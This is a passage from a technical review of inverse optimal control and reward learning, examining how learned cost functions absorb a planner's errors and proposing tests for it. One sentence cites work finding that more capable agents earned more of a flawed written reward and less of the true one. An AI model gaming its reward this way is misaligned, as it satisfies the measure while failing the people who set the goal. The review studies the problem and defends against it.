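If the planner starts from 0, the fitted θ is 1.56, so a planner that runs to convergence will overshoot by 0.56. The overshoot is only 0.06 if the network proposes 0.9, because the fitted θ is then 1.06. Huang and colleagues trained the network for five rounds without the planner so that its proposals would be good from the start, and they note that allowing the planner only two iterations pushes the network to improve them further. When they replaced the network's proposals with a fixed plan of constant speed and no steering, the average error rose to 2.672 metres, a much larger increase than from using hand-tuned weights. Much of the correction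 for a short search may therefore be in the starting plan rather than in the cost.

Huang and colleagues also varied the training planner while keeping the test planner fixed. The second column of the table gives the fraction of the gap that would remain with each training planner if the features were linear.

| Training planner | Gap left | Planning error in testing (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 iterations, α = 1 | 0% | 1.856 |
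| 3 iterations, α = 0.4 | 22% | 1.551 |
| 2 iterations, α = 0.4 | 36% | 1.583 |
| 3 iterations, α = 0.2 | 51% | 1.549 |

The comparison gives no sign that early stopping did much harm to this cost. If compensation for early stopping were the main source of error in testing, the planner that leaves 51% of the gap should have produced the worst cost and the planner that leaves none of it the best, but the results are closer to the opposite. Huang and colleagues blame the poor result at α = 1 on unstable optimisation, which disrupts the training of both the cost and the prediction network. The comparison is imperfect because each row also has its own retrained prediction network and starting plans, and the differences among the last three rows are small.

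The comparison with hand-tuned weights shows only that the fitted cost did better with the 50-iteration planner. To measure the effect of the planner change, the researchers would have needed to run the fitted weights with the two-iteration planner as well, or to fit a second set of weights through the 50-iteration planner. The hand-tuned weights are not a neutral standard either, because an engineer who adjusts weights until the car drives well can also end up with weights that absorb a planner's errors. All seven fitted weights were within a factor of two of the hand-tuned ones. The other two weights, for collisions and red lights, were fixed at 10 in both sets.

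Huang and colleagues warn that the fitted weights may not reflect what human drivers care about, and call them "unsuitable for other frameworks". They explain that the features have very different scales, and that the weights balance these scales to make the optimisation easier. Different scales alone would not prevent reuse, since another planner could measure the features in the same units. The more serious problem is that training may have chosen some weights because they helped a two-iteration search. Such weights would be weaker evidence of what drivers care about, and a planner that can optimise without this help would not need them. The researchers did not test the weights in another framework, so their warning is a judgement.

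### Costs that make the search easier

Two other studies offer some support for the idea that training through a planner makes the planner's search easier. Amos and Yarats trained a network to turn two numbers into a sequence of 20 actions for balancing a pole on a moving cart, so the planner had to search over only those two numbers. The cost and the dynamics were known and fixed, so only changes to the network could alter how the cost varied with the two numbers. When the training gradient passed through the search, the problem stayed easy to search. When the gradient ignored how the search had found the plan, the network did well at first, but further training made the problem harder to search and performance fell. The network learned a way of encoding actions, not a cost, but the result is still relevant because the search depends only on the combination of the two.

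The other study, *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), did learn a cost. It used three days of recorded landings at Seattle-Tacoma airport to infer how controllers route aircraft. It divided the airspace into small cells and gave each a penalty J, so that a kilometre of flight through a cell costs 1 + J. The planner was a version of *A\* search*, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. It had 30 seconds to find each route. If it failed, the training treated the planned route as empty. The share of searches that timed out fell as training went on.

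The researchers attribute the fall to the planner's estimate of the remaining cost, which is the shortest distance the aircraft could fly to its goal and leaves out J. Every penalty starts at 100, so with 20 kilometres to go, the estimate is 20 but the actual cost is at least 2,020. An estimate that low gives the search almost no guidance, so it has to examine a huge number of partial routes. Training lowers the penalties in cells where real aircraft flew. Once J is close to zero along an arrival route, the actual cost of those 20 kilometres is also about 20, and the search can follow the route quickly.

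The study shows that a learned cost can become easier for its planner to search, but not that this makes the cost wrong. Controllers presumably prefer the standard arrival routes, and any cost that reflected this preference would make the search faster than a uniform penalty of 100 would.

The handling of time-outs is a better reason for suspicion. Each update raises the penalty in cells on the planned route and lowers it in cells on the recorded one. When the planner reproduces the recorded route, the two changes cancel. After a time-out there is no planned route, so the update only lowers penalties. Each point on the recorded route lowers its cell's penalty by 10, so ten points in one cell, with no offsetting increase, bring it from 100 to zero. Routes on which the planner times out therefore get extra reductions, and a planner with a longer time limit would have produced a different cost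 function from the same flights. The researchers also used only recorded routes for the first 1,000 updates, because time-outs were so common. Some of the later fall in time-outs is therefore a direct result of the training procedure.

Tolstaya and colleagues expect the cost to carry over to new kinds of aircraft without retraining, because it is separate from the planner. They did not test this, as they ran the cost with only one planner. Running it with a longer time limit, or with a search that does not rely on the distance estimate, would have shown whether the extra reductions matter.

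### A search that starts on the wrong side

A search can run to completion and still return the wrong plan. Bharadhwaj et al. (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, describe planners that improve a plan by gradient descent as prone to local optima. To see what this does to a fitted cost, suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and u is its sideways position, with negative values to the left. The cost is

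C(u) = (u² − 1)² + θu.

The first term is lowest at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0, where the obstacle is. The second term tilts the curve, so a negative θ favours the right. At the true θ of −0.3, the lowest point is at u = 1.04, with a cost of −0.31, and the demonstrator chooses it. There is also a local minimum at u = −0.96, with a cost of 0.29.

The planner starts at u = −0.5 and moves downhill until it reaches a minimum. With the true θ, it stops at −0.96, on the wrong side. The loop can reduce the mismatch a little by lowering θ, which tilts the curve further and moves the left minimum towards the centre. At θ = −1.5, this minimum has reached −0.65. Just below −1.5, the slope at the starting position changes sign, so the planner moves right instead and stops at 1.15. The squared mismatch drops from 2.8 to 0.01.

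The planner now stops slightly too far to the right, so the next gradient step on the mismatch raises θ again. This takes θ back over the threshold and the planner returns to the left, so θ will hover around −1.5. If the engineer keeps the best value found, it will be just below that, say −1.51, which is five times the true preference for the right. If the starting plan is further left than −0.58, the loop has to remove the left minimum altogether, which requires a θ below −1.54.

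How much θ is exaggerated depends on where the search starts. From −0.2, θ only has to fall below −0.77 for the planner to reach the correct side, and from −0.1 it only has to fall below −0.40. From anywhere to the right of −0.08, the planner reaches the correct side with the true θ of −0.3, and the loop can recover that value exactly. The learned value of −1.51 therefore mostly reflects the planner's starting plan rather than how strongly the driver feels about passing on the right.

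Now suppose roadworks add a penalty of 1 everywhere on the right. With the true θ, the cost is 0.69 on the right and still 0.29 on the left, so the car should pass on the left. The table shows the position each planner chooses with each cost function, with that position's true cost in brackets. The local planner follows slopes, which a constant penalty doesn't change.

| Planner and cost | No roadworks | Roadworks on the right |
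|---|---|---|
| Local search, true θ | −0.96 (0.29) | −0.96 (0.29) |
| Local search, fitted θ | 1.15 (−0.24) | 1.15 (0.76) |
| Global search, true θ | 1.04 (−0.31) | −0.96 (0.29) |
| Global search, fitted θ | 1.15 (−0.24) | 1.15 (0.76) |

A global planner, which compares both sides and chooses the one with the lower cost, does almost as well with the fitted cost as with the true one when there are no roadworks. A test on the original situation would therefore suggest that the fitted cost still works after the change of planner. When the roadworks are added, the global planner using the fitted cost drives into them. With the true cost, it goes left if the roadworks penalty exceeds 0.60, but with the fitted cost it goes left only if the penalty exceeds 2.63.

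The local planner makes the same mistake with the fitted cost, although it would have been right with the true cost. In the earlier stopping-distance example, by contrast, the fitted cost worked perfectly for its own planner at every goal. A demonstration recorded during the roadworks would expose the problem, because the local planner matches that demonstration only when θ is above −1.5 and the original one only when θ is below −1.5.

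For a blocked lane change, Jain and colleagues designed a surrogate with a lower penalty for collisions, which is a realistic example of the same correction. They searched for it deliberately, but a fitting loop would produce it without anyone intending it.

Sampling can avoid the problem if it covers enough ground. Suppose the cross-entropy method starts from a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the best 10 of 100 samples. With the true θ, about 11 of the 100 will fall in the part of the right-hand dip that is lower than anything on the left. Nearly all the samples it keeps will then be on the right, so nothing pushes the loop to exaggerate θ. With a standard deviation of 0.25, practically no samples reach that part, and the search settles on the left, as gradient descent does. Amos and Yarats recommend their differentiable version of the method for cases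 where unrolled gradient descent hits a local optimum, and Bharadhwaj et al. alternate between sampling and gradient steps. Upgrading an existing controller to either of these is the kind of planner change shown in the table, from a local search to a more global one.

### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

Another way to keep the starting plan from influencing the learned cost is to examine the cost only around the demonstration. The method in Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) assumes only that the demonstrator's behaviour is better than small variations on it. It uses the slope and curvature of the candidate cost at the demonstrated trajectory, so it does not need to run a planner from another starting point.

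In the example, the slope at the demonstrated position must be zero, so 4u³ − 4u + θ = 0. Setting u = 1.0356, which rounds to 1.04, gives θ = −0.3. The method recovers the true value without the fivefold exaggeration, and a local planner that starts on the right will reproduce the demonstration.

A global planner's choice also depends on how the costs of the two sides compare, which the slope at one point does not determine. Suppose the cost includes another term that adds w whenever the car is on the left. This term is zero everywhere near the demonstration, so w does not affect the slope or curvature there, and every value of w fits equally well. If w is below −0.60, a global planner will pass on the left. The learned value of w depends on its starting value, or on a rule that pulls undetermined weights towards zero.

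Even where the local shape determines the answer, a small measurement error may change it. If the demonstrator is measured at 0.98 instead of 1.04, the same equation gives θ = +0.16, and a global planner goes left. Assuming that the demonstrator compared both sides would rule out this value, since someone who preferred the left would not have gone right. But the demonstrator may never have considered the other side.

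Huang and colleagues' system has a similar gap. Its network produces three possible futures, each with its own starting plan for the car. The published training procedure uses the future closest to what happened on the road, so the planner usually starts from the manoeuvre that the human driver chose. In testing, the system uses the future to which the network gives the highest probability. The network therefore determines the manoeuvre, and the cost function mainly refines it. This protects the weights from the kind of distortion that turned −0.3 into −1.51, but it also means that training does little to make them rank one manoeuvre above another. A planner that searched across manoeuvres would have to rely on the weights for that ranking.

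## Experiments that reuse a learned cost with another planner

*Teaching robot navigation behaviors to optimal RRT planners* (Pérez Higueras, Caballero and Merino, 2017) lists the ability to share a learned reward between different planners as an advantage of inverse reinforcement learning. A simple test would be to freeze a fitted cost, run it with its training planner and with another planner on the same tasks, and score both by the true cost. Researchers would also run both planners on the true cost to check whether the new planner is simply worse. Published experiments rarely take this form, usually because the task changes along with the planner or the cost keeps changing during the comparison.

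### Costs for robots that drive among people and on roads

Pérez Higueras and colleagues wanted a telepresence robot, which a remote user steers, to move politely among people. Their planner, *RRT\**, picks random points around the robot, connects them into a tree of possible paths, and rearranges the tree whenever it finds a lower-cost connection. With unlimited time it would approach the lowest-cost path, but a robot has to stop it early, so two runs on the same problem give slightly different paths. The fitting loop therefore runs the planner several times in each situation and averages the results. If the planned paths pass closer to people than the demonstrated ones, the loop raises the weight on closeness to people, and it adjusts the other features' weights in the same way.

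Averaging removes the random variation but not the planner's error. A path found in limited time usually has a higher cost than the optimal path, and never a lower one, so the average is too high and the loop may shift the weights to compensate. The researchers checked the fitted weights against a known cost, using demonstrations that a motion planner had generated from that cost. This check could miss the problem, because if that planner had the same time limit as the one in the loop, both would make the same kind of error and the true weights would fit. A person steering the robot doesn't make RRT\*'s errors. The fitted cost was also meant for an ordinary RRT\* planner, so the tests on a real robot provide little evidence about other algorithms.

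Lee, Vlahov and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Vision-based Imitation Learning*, trained a neural network to imitate driving from camera images. They then used a technique for interpreting networks to extract a *costmap*, which assigns a cost to each patch of ground, and an MPC controller planned on this map. In environments new to the system, the costmap outperformed those from other leading methods.

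A cost fitted without the controller cannot compensate for that controller's errors. The result is therefore encouraging for reuse, since a cost learned by imitation worked in a planner. But the experiment compared only costmaps, so it does not show how much the driving would change if a different planner used the same map.

### A longer horizon for a quadrotor

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024) did change the horizon while keeping the cost fixed, in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Differential dynamic programming improves a whole trajectory step by step. It also produces a feedback rule that corrects each planned action if the actual state differs from the planned one. Cao and colleagues used this rule to compare two ways of fitting a cost. The *open-loop* fit matches the planned trajectory to the demonstrated one. The *closed-loop* fit compares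 the demonstrator's action in each recorded state with the action the feedback rule would give there.

A small problem from their paper shows why this matters. A position x starts at 1, and each of two steps adds an action u to it. Each step costs ½(θx² + u²), and the final position costs another ½x². The best first action moves x towards zero by a fraction (2θ + 1)/(2θ + 3) of its value, and the best second action halves the remaining distance. If the true θ is 1, the fraction is 0.6.

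If a gust adds 0.1 after the first action, x is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The demonstrator reacts to the new position and finishes at 0.25. No undisturbed plan matches this trajectory exactly. The closest plan has a fraction of 0.54, which corresponds to θ = 0.67, so the gust makes the open-loop fit underestimate the true weight by a third. The closed-loop fit still returns θ = 1, because the demonstrator's first action was 0.6 of the position at the time. In this problem, the effects of gusts in both directions would cancel out over many demonstrations, but Cao and colleagues show that they generally do not cancel in nonlinear systems.

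They then fitted costs to a demonstration by a real quadrotor drone, which had to fly through two gates and stop at a goal. The cost penalises distance from the centre of each gate around a set time in the flight, distance from the goal at the end, and acceleration throughout. They fitted only the two gate weights, which had to add up to 1. The open-loop fit gave 0.74 to the first gate and 0.26 to the second, and the closed-loop fit gave 0.45 and 0.55.

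Both fits used a horizon of 30 steps. In each test, the researchers either lengthened the horizon to 40 steps or changed the start, the goal or the position of the second gate. The table gives the quadrotor's closest distance to the centre of the second gate, in metres, averaged over five flights.

| Setting | Closed-loop cost | Open-loop cost |
|---|---|---|
| As in training, 30 steps | 0.58 | 0.87 |
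| Horizon of 40 steps | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| First new start | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Second new start | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| New goal | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Second gate moved by 0.5 m | 0.63 | 1.14 |

The quadrotor flew through both gates in every row with the closed-loop cost, but with the open-loop cost it missed the second gate under all the new settings. The longer horizon probably did not cause that failure. The gate was 1.5 metres wide, so its sides were 0.75 metres from its centre, and the start, the goal and the gate centres were all 1 metre above the floor in training. A flight that stayed 0.87 metres from the centre must already have passed outside the gate, or very nearly.

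The closed-loop cost failed when the researchers moved the second gate by 0.7 metres instead of 0.5. The quadrotor missed the gate and did not get close to the goal. The planner was the same as in training, so this is a failure to generalise to a new task.

The success at 40 steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because the quadrotor planned its whole flight to the goal in both cases. Unlike in the lane-change example, the learned cost had no short horizon to compensate for. The ten extra steps mostly gave the quadrotor more time.

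Cao and colleagues also ran simulations of a pole on a cart, a quadrotor, a two-link arm and a rocket. They fitted parameters of the cost and the dynamics together, then tested them with a horizon of 20 steps, a new random start and random disturbances. On average, the parameters fitted in closed loop performed about as well as the true ones. The horizon and the start changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The success is unsurprising because the closed-loop fit had recovered the true parameters almost exactly, and the true cost does not depend on the planner.

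The open-loop fits show more about how errors get into a cost. With limits on states and actions, the fitted parameters for the cart, the quadrotor and the rocket moved further from their true values while the mismatch with the demonstrations fell. An engineer who saw only the mismatch would have thought the fit was improving.

### Pouring almonds with a frozen cost

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports the largest drop in performance on a real robot. Its method learns a cost and a controller at the same time. It assumes that the probability of a demonstrator choosing a trajectory rises exponentially as the trajectory's cost falls. The method fits the cost by lowering it along demonstrated trajectories and raising it along trajectories from the robot's current controller. After each change in the cost, a limited update improves the controller, which then supplies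 new trajectories for the next round.

A PR2, a two-armed research robot, learned two tasks this way from people who guided its arm by hand: placing a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack, and pouring almonds into a cup that it located by camera. Finn and colleagues then froze the learned cost and optimised a new controller on it. They also tried an earlier method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits the cost against trajectories from a fixed controller.

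| Task | Controller trained with the cost | New controller on the frozen cost | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |

The pouring figures are the share of almonds that landed in the target cup, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers put 15 almonds in the robot's cup, so the average fell from about 13 almonds to 5. Each average covers two positions of the target cup.

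Several things besides the planner changed between the 84.7% and the 34% results. The better controller had trained at the test position while the loop was still adjusting the cost to trajectories from that position. For the 34% result, the frozen cost had to work at a position it had not been fitted to. Finn and colleagues suspect that this was the main difficulty, since the demonstrations covered only a small part of the task's variation. They also don't name the method that optimised the new controller, so it may have been the same policy search as before.

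The dish rack result matters just as much. The target position changed there too, and a new controller still succeeded every time. The new slot lay between demonstrated slots, and the cost network received the gripper's position relative to the target directly. In the pouring task, the network had to infer the cup's position from camera features. The dish rack result therefore shows that a neural network cost can still work when a new controller is optimised against it, if the task is simple and the new case is close to the demonstrated ones.

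Finn and colleagues say the pouring cost explains the demonstrations only locally. As a one-number example of how this can happen, suppose the demonstrator chooses u = 1, and the controller starts at 0.8 and moves slowly, so all its samples fall between 0.5 and 1.5. The loop can get the cost right in this range, with a minimum at 1. Nothing determines the cost outside the range, and the neural network may happen to have a lower minimum at u = 4. The loop would raise the cost there if the controller sampled it, because no demonstration is nearby. The controller never does, but a new optimisation that starts from scratch might reach u = 4.

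This is a problem of *coverage*, meaning that the cost is unreliable wherever the fitting loop had no trajectories. In the earlier ten-step example of compensation, the fitted cost was wrong at the demonstration itself, so an exact planner failed even on the training task. With poor coverage, however, the cost can be right near the demonstration, so a better planner will do well if it stays there and may fail only if it goes elsewhere.

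The dish rack results favour coverage as an explanation for the failures in this study. Both methods used the same kind of neural network and a similar number of trajectories, 90 for the new method and 100 for the earlier one. The main difference was that the new method kept adding trajectories from an improving controller, which went wherever the current cost was too low. The cost it learned worked with a new controller every time, whereas the earlier method's cost never did.

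For difficult tasks, Finn and colleagues recommend keeping the controller and discarding the cost, much as Nijkamp and colleagues kept their sampler and discarded the energy.

### A frozen reward and a new learner

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, kept the task fixed. Like Knox and colleagues, they learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips rather than from demonstrations. An agent called the *sampler* produces the clips and trains on the reward while it is still being learned. Most earlier studies had judged a learned reward by the sampler's performance. McKinney and colleagues also froze the final reward and trained a new agent on it, the *relearner*, starting from random behaviour. A computer made the comparisons using a known true reward, which they also used to score both agents.

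Their larger test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training varied, up to 8 million steps in the environment. The researchers learned ten rewards at each amount of training and trained five relearners on each reward. With more training, the sampler ran better, but the relearners did worse.

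The relearners used the same algorithm and settings as the sampler, so the difference must come from each agent's training history. The sampler already ran well by the time it was trained on the final reward, while the relearners started training on that reward with random movements. This resembles a local planner that finds the right plan only when it starts from a good one.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the result depends on which behaviors the clips cover. A well-trained sampler runs fast in nearly all its clips, so few comparisons cover the stages between stumbling and running, and the learned reward is of little help in training a new policy. Consistent with this, clips from the longest training runs were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from the shortest were spread more evenly. Adding slow clips to the data from a well-trained sampler would have tested the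 hypothesis more directly.

In a second test, the algorithm changed as well. The environment was a 400-cell grid where a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The sampler used a form of Q-learning that chooses partly at random but favours better actions. For the relearner, McKinney and colleagues computed the best policy of this kind exactly, with the same degree of randomness. This is close to the ideal experiment because the reward, environment and task stayed the same while an exact planner replaced the approximate one used in training.

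The result depended on the form of the learned reward. When the reward was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When it was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well in both cases, so their performance could not have been used to tell the two kinds of reward apart.

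Coverage again explains the difference. The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward in the outside room. A single network sometimes gave a very high reward to a cell there, and an exact solver will find such a cell anywhere. Each of the five networks trained on a different random selection of the comparisons, so they tended to make different mistakes. If one network gives an outside cell a reward of 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, so an agent will still prefer an inside cell with a reward of 10.

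In a smaller grid of 100 cells with a single goal, the relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the samplers longer did not hurt the relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple environment the sampler either finds the best policy for each reward learned during training or fails completely. In the first case the sampler is in effect already an exact planner, so replacing it changes little.

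These experiments are better controlled than those on robots, but less like the fitting loop. No planner had to match a demonstration, so there was no particular reason for the learned rewards to compensate for the sampler's errors. The failures show that a reward that works with an approximate planner can fail with an exact one, even without such compensation. The true rewards were also very simple, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that larger systems fail for the same reasons or that averaging several networks would help in those systems.

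They also cite earlier work with mixed results. Ni and others learned rewards from demonstrations, and new agents using those rewards matched the expert's performance. Pan and others studied handwritten rewards with deliberate mistakes, and found that more capable agents sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. Their comparison changes the planner while keeping the cost fixed, although the cost was not learned.

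### States that only the planner imagines

The most recent experiment, in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, August 2026), concerns the planner's internal model. This is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates how these numbers will change. The task is to reach a goal in two simulated rooms connected by a door. The planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, using the world model to predict the next 25 steps and assigning a cost to the last predicted state.

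The original cost is the squared distance between that state's 192 numbers and those of the goal image. With this cost, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The distance between the numbers stops growing once two places are about 80 units apart, and shrinks slightly beyond 120. A planner far from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away.

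Singh tried two replacements for this cost and left the rest of the planner unchanged. One calculates positions from the 192 numbers with a linear formula, then measures the distance between them. The other is a small neural network, trained on recorded frames, that estimates how many steps separate two images. With this step estimate, the planner reached 98% of the distant goals. The estimate works as a terminal cost because it covers the roughly 75 steps that the planner does not simulate. It also accounts for the wall. For places the same distance apart, the estimate was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them.

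The estimate was trained on real frames, but the planner applies it to imagined states. Singh measured how much this difference mattered in two trained copies of the world model, one from a reproduction study and one from the original developers.

| | Reproduction | Original developers' copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error after one step | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Error of the step estimate, real frames | 12.47 | 10.37 |
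| Error of the step estimate, imagined states | 12.86 (+3%) | 18.04 (+74%) |
| Distant goals reached, original cost | 26% | 14% |
| Distant goals reached, distance between positions | 88% | 70% |
| Distant goals reached, step estimate | 98% | 34%, after retraining |

On real frames, the step estimate was slightly more accurate for the developers' copy. Its error rose by 74% on imagined states, because that copy's predictions drift further from anything the encoder produces from a real image. The planner's own model causes this coverage problem. Even if the planner considers only ordinary routes, a poor model predicts states for them that the cost was never fitted to.

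Planning success is less closely tied to this loss of accuracy than the table suggests. The 34% success rate is for a version of the estimate retrained on both real and imagined states, whose error was only 11% higher on the imagined ones. Singh does not give a success rate for the estimate with the 74% loss. The retrained version still did much worse than the simple distance between positions, which reached 70% of the goals with the same predictor. One possible reason is that Singh measured the errors on states imagined from recorded actions, whereas the planner tries 300 sequences of actions in each of 30 rounds and keeps the ones with the lowest estimated cost. This favours states where the estimate is too low, which may be rare among recorded actions.

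Singh also compared success across four copies of the world model, all with the original cost formula. The planner reached 80% of the distant goals with the copy that had the largest known prediction error, 0.829, but only 26% with a copy that had an error of 0.116. Switching from the first copy to the second for its better predictions, while keeping the formula, would have made the planner much worse. With either of the new costs, however, the planner did better using the second copy than it had using any of the four with the original cost.

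None of these comparisons isolates a change of model. Each copy has its own encoder, so the same formula produces a different cost in each, and Singh fitted the step estimate separately for each copy that used it. A cleaner test would use the same encoder and step estimate with two different predictors. The evidence also comes from a single simple environment, with one training run per copy and 50 attempts per success rate. Singh is an independent researcher and worked alone.

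### Which results isolate the planner

The table below also includes three experiments from earlier sections, by Huang and colleagues, Amos and Yarats, and Knox and colleagues. It leaves out the work of Jain and colleagues because they never used their surrogates with a better planner.

Only the experiments on a curve-fitting problem and small grid worlds clearly changed the planner and nothing else. They used computer-generated data, so none tested a cost fitted to human demonstrations. The robot experiments changed other things along with the planner, both when the reused cost worked and when it failed.

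| Experiment | Fitted with | Reused with | What else changed | Result | Isolates a planner change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez Higueras and colleagues, robot among people | RRT\* | RRT\* | New situations | Reproduced the demonstrated behaviour | No, same algorithm |
| Lee and colleagues, driving | Imitation by a neural network | MPC | New environments | Outperformed other costmaps | No |
| Cao and colleagues, quadrotor, closed-loop cost | 30 steps | 40 steps | Length of the flight | Passed both gates | Partly |
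| Same cost, gate moved by 0.7 m | 30 steps | 30 steps | Task | Missed the gate | No, same planner |
| Cao and colleagues' simulations, closed-loop fit | Various horizons | 20 steps | Start and disturbances | About as good as the true parameters | No |
| Finn and colleagues, dish | Controller trained with the cost | New controller | Target position, cost frozen | 100%, then 100% | No |
| Finn and colleagues, pouring | Controller trained with the cost | New controller | Target position, cost frozen | 84.7%, then 34% | No |
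| McKinney and colleagues, running robot | Sampler | Same algorithm from scratch | Reward frozen | Worse after more sampler training | Partly, starting point |
| McKinney and colleagues, two rooms, one network | Q-learning | Exact solver | Reward frozen | Some much better, almost as many much worse | Yes |
| McKinney and colleagues, two rooms, five networks | Q-learning | Exact solver | Reward frozen | All at least as good | Yes |
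| Singh, step estimate | Recorded frames, no planner | Cross-entropy method | Encoder, predictor and estimate | 98% with one model, 34% with another | No |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 2 iterations | Up to 50 iterations | No run of the same weights with 2 iterations | Better than hand-tuned weights | No |
| Amos and Yarats, curve fitting | 10 gradient steps | Other numbers of steps | Nothing | Unreasonable predictions | Yes |
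| Knox and colleagues, grid worlds | Comparisons of clips, no planner | One-step and long-horizon planners | Nothing | Equally good in 1,005 of 1,080 runs | Yes |

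## Detecting and reducing dependence on the planner

Few published experiments change only the planner, but an engineer who already has a fitting loop and a simulator can run such a test on their own cost function. Three tests are useful, and each misses something that another can detect. The remedies are less settled because researchers have tried several but have rarely tested the resulting cost functions with a different planner.

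### The crossed test

The most informative test fits a cost through each of several planners and then runs every cost with every planner.

1. Choose the planners. They should include the one in use, the strongest one affordable and any likely replacement.
2. Fit one cost through each planner, using the same demonstrations, features and starting parameters.
3. Run every cost with every planner in the same situations, some of them demonstrated and some new.
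4. Score each rollout by the true cost, or by its distance from held-out demonstrations if the true cost is unknown.
5. If the true cost is known, run it with every planner as a control.

The table uses the earlier lane-change example, in which a lane change has a true cost of 3 and saves g per step for ten steps. It shows how much each combination's true cost per drive exceeds the demonstrator's on average, with g spread evenly between 0 and 0.6.

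| Cost | Run with 2 steps | Run with 5 steps | Run with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with 2 steps (0.6) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Fitted with 5 steps (1.5) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Fitted with 10 steps (3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| True cost (3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each of the three fitted costs performs perfectly with the planner it was trained with and worse with the others. This pattern usually means that a cost has absorbed its planner's errors, but running the true cost with the same planners as a control can reveal a different cause. The cost fitted with the ten-step planner is exactly right, and it fails with the shorter planners only because they are too weak to use it. The true cost fails with them by the same amount.

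With the ten-step planner, the true cost scores 0, so the fitted costs must be causing the 0.48 and 0.19 above it. With the five-step planner, the true cost scores 0.75, and the cost fitted with two steps improves on that, scoring 0.27. An engineer who looked only at the top row would see that fitted cost getting steadily worse and might blame it for the five-step planner's weakness.

When the demonstrators are human, no true cost is available to plan with, but the engineer can write down a plausible one, generate demonstrations from it with the strongest planner, and run the test in simulation. This shows whether the fitting loop tends to absorb planner errors, but not how much it absorbed when fitting the real demonstrations. Random variation between fits can also look like dependence on the planner, so it helps to repeat each fit a few times.

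The test needs a separate fit for every planner and covers only the planners included. Ott and colleagues used a similar design with their neural differential equations.

### Changing one setting at a time

A test that needs less computation is to freeze a single fitted cost and vary the number of optimisation steps, the horizon or the starting plan. Results that are best at the training value and worse on both sides of it are a warning sign. In the earlier one-number problem, the fitted cost showed this pattern around the ten steps used in training, whereas the true cost gave better results with every extra step.

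Changing two planner settings together can hide the fitted cost's dependence on the planner. If the engineer doubles the number of steps to twenty but halves the step size, the planner returns 0.985 with the fitted cost. This is close to the correct answer of 1, so the transfer looks successful.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, trained small networks to solve puzzles by gradient descent on a learned energy. The descent changes an internal list of numbers, from which the network computes its answer. Training used only four iterations, but accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles kept rising as the researchers allowed more, with diminishing gains. By contrast, the gradient-descent model of Amos and Yarats got worse with more iterations, and its predictions soon became unreasonable.

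A horizon test should keep the length of the task fixed, unlike the quadrotor test of Cao and colleagues.

Tests should use starting plans on both sides of the one used in training. In the obstacle example, training started the search at −0.5 and exaggerated the cost's preference for the right side fivefold. With this cost, every start further to the right also reaches the correct side, which makes the cost look robust. A start at −0.8 stops at −0.64, on the wrong side, but the search also fails from there with the true cost, so this failure does not prove that the fitted cost is wrong. The exaggeration becomes clear only when roadworks make the left side better. Tests should therefore vary the situations as well as the planner's settings.

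### Checking whether the demonstration is near a minimum

If the demonstrator behaved optimally and the fitted cost is right, the demonstration should be a minimum of that cost. An engineer can check this with the same horizon as the planner that will use the cost.

The first step is to calculate the slope of the cost at the demonstrated actions. Multiplying the cost by ten also multiplies the slope by ten, so the slope alone is hard to interpret. Dividing it by the curvature removes the scale and estimates the distance to the minimum. In the one-number problem, the fitted cost ½(u − 1.535)² has a slope of −0.535 and a curvature of 1 at the demonstrated u = 1, so the minimum is 0.535 away, at u = 1.535. If the demonstrator was at a limit, such as full braking, only the directions that the limit allows should count.

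The second step is to run a strong solver from many starting plans, including the demonstration itself, and calculate the gap

C(ξ) − C(best plan found).

Here the gap is ½ × 0.535² = 0.143, about 12% of the cost difference between the planner's starting plan and the minimum. The real gap may be larger than measured, since even a strong solver can miss the best plan.

A large slope suggests the training planner stopped early. A slope near zero with a large gap means the cost has a lower minimum elsewhere that the training planner never reached. This can happen because the planner's search was local or because the fitting loop included no trajectories near that minimum.

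A choice between two manoeuvres has no slope, so only the gap is useful. With the lane-change cost of 0.6 and g = 0.1, the demonstrator stays in the slow lane. Over two steps, staying costs 0.2 and changing lanes costs 0.6, so the demonstration is optimal and the gap is zero. Over ten steps, staying costs 1 and changing still costs 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. The engineer would miss the problem by measuring the gap only over the training planner's two-step horizon.

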